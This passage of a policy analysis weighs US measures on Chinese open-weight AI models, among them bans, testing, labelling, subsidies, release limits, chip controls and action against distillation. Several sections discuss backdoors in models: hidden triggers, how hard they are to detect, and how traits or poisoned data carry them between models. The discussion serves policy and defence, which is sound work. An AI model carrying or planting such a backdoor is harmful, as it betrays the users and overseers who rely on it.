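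Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a ban would also weaken the United States commercially, and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices, reduced choice, slowed American innovation and helped Chinese carmakers dominate other markets. The last effect is doubtful, since Chinese carmakers might have won those markets anyway. But the comparison does show that a ban can give American developers more customers at home while having no effect in Brazil or Indonesia, where China's adoption lead could keep growing.

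China treats American models in much the same way. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Beijing has approved no American model for use in China, although the authorities have tolerated researchers using them through foreign proxies. More recently, the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing surveillance risks. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese leaders may fear depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis, and that they know a developer can build its own views, or a trigger, into a model. Each government therefore treats the other's models as a security risk, though neither has shown that a backdoor exists.

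### Testing, labelling and tracing

The CNAS analyst, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, opposes an immediate ban because a government that bans models without publishing evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. He wants the government to test Chinese models first. *Red Lines*, his earlier CNAS report, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a model's release.

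That would be much faster than the department has acted in the past. Its testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but according to the analyst, the department's leaders then held back the results for months. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute later published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. He thinks regular testing would cost $60 million a year, which is very little compared with what a leading laboratory spends.

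The tests would inform standards. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can write guidelines but can't make anyone follow them. Its rules for protecting sensitive government information also began as guidance, and defence contracts now require them. Cloud companies might adopt a standard for models in the same way, first to satisfy large customers and later because federal buyers insist. These companies could do more than they do now. Microsoft, for example, says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the open-weight Chinese ones.

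Testers can measure how easily an attacker hijacks an agent or how often a model repeats Communist Party positions, but they cannot reliably detect backdoors, which the analyst wrongly lists as measurable. Even researchers who know that a backdoor exists often fail to find it, and 72 hours of testing would catch only crude ones. A standard that declared any model which passed it "safe" could make buyers less careful about backdoors, the danger that the tests detect least reliably.

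Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models from every country to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can enter the American market. This is fairer than a ban by nationality, and harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. But if a model fails after its developer has published the weights, the rule will only stop law-abiding companies from using it, because the weights will still be available to everyone else.

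Amodei would require models to be tested before release, with less capable models exempt. He accepts that the tests would have to be global, and thinks Beijing might agree because AI-designed biological weapons threaten China too. Tech Policy Press notes that China already reviews AI services before launch to control their content, and could easily adapt that system to safety. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which shows that a Chinese company will sometimes delay a dangerous release. Without China's agreement, mandatory testing would mostly constrain American developers, while the strongest open-weight models would come from elsewhere.

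Requiring labels is a milder measure. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* carries a Reuters report from November 2026 that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials saw this as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. The option reported in July was a ban, so the administration seems to have become more cautious, at least around President Trump's November meeting with Xi. The CNAS analyst thinks labels would mean little without published test results, because a customer who reads "contains Qwen" doesn't learn whether Qwen is dangerous.

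The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a label listing the models inside a product, which would be more useful to security teams than to shoppers. If researchers found a backdoor in Qwen, a hospital with these lists could identify the affected software the same day, whereas today it would have to ask every supplier. The lists would not detect backdoors, but they would shorten the time it takes to remove one after it is found.

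Regulators would have to decide what goes on the list. Kimi clearly belongs there for Cursor's Composer 2, which starts from Kimi's weights. The American model Inkling has a much weaker link, since it has its own base and only learned from some data that Kimi generated. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that hidden traits passed from one model to another through sequences of numbers only when both had the same starting weights. A list of base models would therefore cover the most direct route for a backdoor. But poisoned text can carry a backdoor between unrelated models, so the list should ideally name major sources of generated training data too.

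### Helping domestic developers to publish

Companies can more easily accept restrictions on Chinese models if they have an alternative. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), House committees examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Their report found that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that the United States bet on closed frontier models and that a cheaper, open alternative may be gaining on them.

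The chairmen asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. The letter's signatories also wanted public computing power for start-ups and researchers, and shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Some signatories would receive this help, and others, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, could sell it to the government. The Energy Department has the Genesis Open Models Initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

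Government support that lasts for years, such as steady access to computing power, is more likely to sustain a lead in open-weight models than a grant for a single training run. First place has gone to a different model about every two months, so such a grant might produce a lead of only a few weeks. Amazon released Ergo, a competitive American open model, eleven days after the chairmen published their report, but one model can't sustain a lead, so the release doesn't refute their finding.

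Government purchasing could matter as much as computing power. Open models earn their developers little, and an agency that only downloaded Ergo would pay Amazon nothing. To help fund developers, agencies would have to buy hosting, adaptation and technical support from them.

Subsidies for American open models reduce the risk from Chinese backdoors only when buyers switch to those models. They also work against the aim of denying technology to rivals. Chinese laboratories have little to copy from American open models while China's own are stronger, but if the subsidies succeed and an American open model becomes the strongest, Chinese laboratories can download it the day it is released. The United States would accept a shorter lead in capability in return for more users and influence.

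### Limiting domestic releases

A government worried mainly about adversary access could instead stop its own developers from publishing their strongest models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so the government would have to act before release.

American policy has moved away from general limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for AI model weights that excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

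The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree most sharply about whether open-weight releases help defenders. The signatories argue that defenders need advanced models because attackers already use them. They also argue that many outside researchers will find weaknesses that a closed developer would miss. They support this with the history of open-source software, but that history is a weak guide to models because weights are much harder to inspect than source code.

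Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to benefit as defenders. In biology, for example, he thinks a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. By contrast, companies can sometimes fix a software flaw within days. He offers no measurements either, and proposes to settle the matter by testing models before release. Tests can show what a model enables an attacker to do, but officials would still have to judge how many attackers will try and how fast hospitals and software companies will respond.

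*Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets and light regulation, argues that limits on access don't work. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave only selected organisations access to the model's hacking skills. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. R Street concludes that restricting one model did not stop the capability from spreading.

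But Vidoc and Aisle were searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws, and flaws are easier to find when you know they exist. The restriction also gave companies with early access several months to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 made similar capabilities available to everyone. A restriction can be worthwhile even if it lasts only a few months, provided defenders use that time.

The commercial cost of limiting open releases depends on what else people can download. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that stopping American releases would send universities, start-ups and governments to Chinese models without slowing China. That is very likely true of a model like Ergo, because a stronger Chinese model is already public. The argument is much weaker for publishing the best closed American model, which rivals could not match for months.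 The case for a limit is therefore strongest for models well ahead of anything people can download, and for capabilities such as biological design, where defences take years to develop.

### Models that a government can switch off

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline over concerns about cyber risk. Both models stayed down worldwide for 18 days. R Street describes this as the discovery of a "kill switch". A foreign company that had built its products on Fable lost access to it because of a US government decision it had no part in.

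Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". R Street argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't commit to technology that officials can turn off, and will use the Chinese models that are available. It gives no figures for how many users switched during those 18 days. The argument doesn't depend on any opinion about China, because even a government that distrusts both powers can keep a copy of GLM-5.2 indefinitely, while its access to Fable can be cut off.

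A country that holds a model's weights is independent of the developer and the developer's government, but it still needs chips to run the model. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies that have American headquarters. A firm in Jakarta or São Paulo can therefore download a Chinese model freely, but may need American permission to buy the hardware for it.

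Chinese models may also become harder to get, although Beijing has so far encouraged releases. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's cabinet, the State Council, has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", or arrangements that make it hard for users to leave. This is good evidence that influence is one of Beijing's aims, but weaker evidence that the strategy works, since many users can easily change models.

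By mid-2026, officials in China were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. In October its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would give open-source exports a simpler licence. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

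Under the exemption, existing copies of Qwen and Kimi would stay legal to share. New models are less certain, because the ministry could refuse even a simpler licence. Foreign users might then be able to rent China's newest model but not keep a copy of it, which would put them in the same position as Fable's customers that June. R Street concludes that an American open ecosystem might become the only one that neither government controls. That would be true of models American developers had already published, but Washington could still block the release of new ones.

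### Slowing rivals down

Chip controls target a developer's ability to make the next model, an ability that releasing weights doesn't give away. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent such chips from data centres in other countries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says Moonshot used chips in Thailand. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls announced a rule in November to close this route (BIS, 2026).

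Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, these would need about 19 months to repeat the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. The rule thus lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to serve customers, but not enough to train a leading model quickly in one place. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

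Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from building models stronger than America's. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake without American ones. American developers have kept the frontier lead throughout, which is consistent with his argument but doesn't show how much of that lead the controls produced. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese laboratories also have less capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

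The controls have not protected the release lead. China took it in December 2024, more than two years after the controls began, because the strongest American laboratories keep their best models closed. The controls may encourage companies that are short of chips, such as Moonshot, to publish weights so that others can run their models. A tighter rule would increase that incentive in the short run, but it would also make Moonshot's next model harder to train.

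Governments can also target individual companies. Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to listed companies. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading Z.ai's models, and it didn't stop the company from making GLM-5.3. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and more Entity List designations were "on the table" for companies that distil American models.

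Sanctions that blocked dealings with Moonshot would probably stop large American hosts from offering K3, because its licence requires them to reach an agreement with the company. They would have less effect on GLM-5.3, whose licence lets anyone use it without contacting Z.ai.

Two earlier measures also addressed distillation. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the government assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would let it sanction them. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation on 23 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

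The letter's signatories and Amodei agree more on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, than on anything else. Both want targeted legal and commercial measures. The signatories add that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which a badly written law could prohibit for American start-ups too. Sobolik, in *America's NIMBY Problem*, a critical article for the Hudson Institute, calls the letter a "lifeline" for Chinese companies and complains that it never mentions China. The signatories avoided the hardest question, whether American leadership benefits when American companies build on Chinese models. But they asked for action against unlawful extraction, so they weren't defending everything the Chinese companies had done.

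A government that punishes a company for distillation should be able to prove the specific charge. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make K3, but because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had fewer than three weeks of access to Fable before it unveiled K3. Anthropic's evidence that Moonshot used older Claude models would be a firmer basis for a penalty.

Action against distillation would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat in the skills they still learn mostly from American models. It would also give the leading developers more reason to keep their models closed, because competitors could copy less from a closed model. The House chairmen want both to stop distillation and to promote American open models, but stopping distillation could make open models harder to promote. The chairmen would then have to rely for open models on companies such as Amazon and Nvidia, which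 are not at the frontier and have other products to sell.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Backdoors | Adversary access | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban foreign models in government | In force for DeepSeek in US civilian agencies; wider limits proposed | Strong protection if agencies can trace derivatives | No effect | Small boost to domestic sales |
| Ban them in business | Officials reportedly considered it in July | Protects more users, but hard to enforce | No effect | Helps at home, may cost users abroad |
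| Test models | CAISI tests some; mandatory tests proposed | Catches crude ones | Helps only if a failed test can stop a release | Little effect |
| Label and trace models | Under consideration | Speeds up removal after a discovery | No effect | May move some buyers to domestic models |
| Support domestic open models | Some federal efforts; more proposed | Gives buyers another supplier | Adds risk if the model is the strongest available | Helps release and adoption leads |
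| Limit domestic releases | No general US limit; China has draft export rules | No effect | Helps while no equal model is public | Protects frontier lead, costs adoption |
| Control chips | In force; US rules tightened in November | No effect | Delays stronger foreign releases | Helps frontier lead |
| Act against distillation | White House memorandum issued; bill and sanctions proposed | No effect | Small delay | Modest help to frontier lead |
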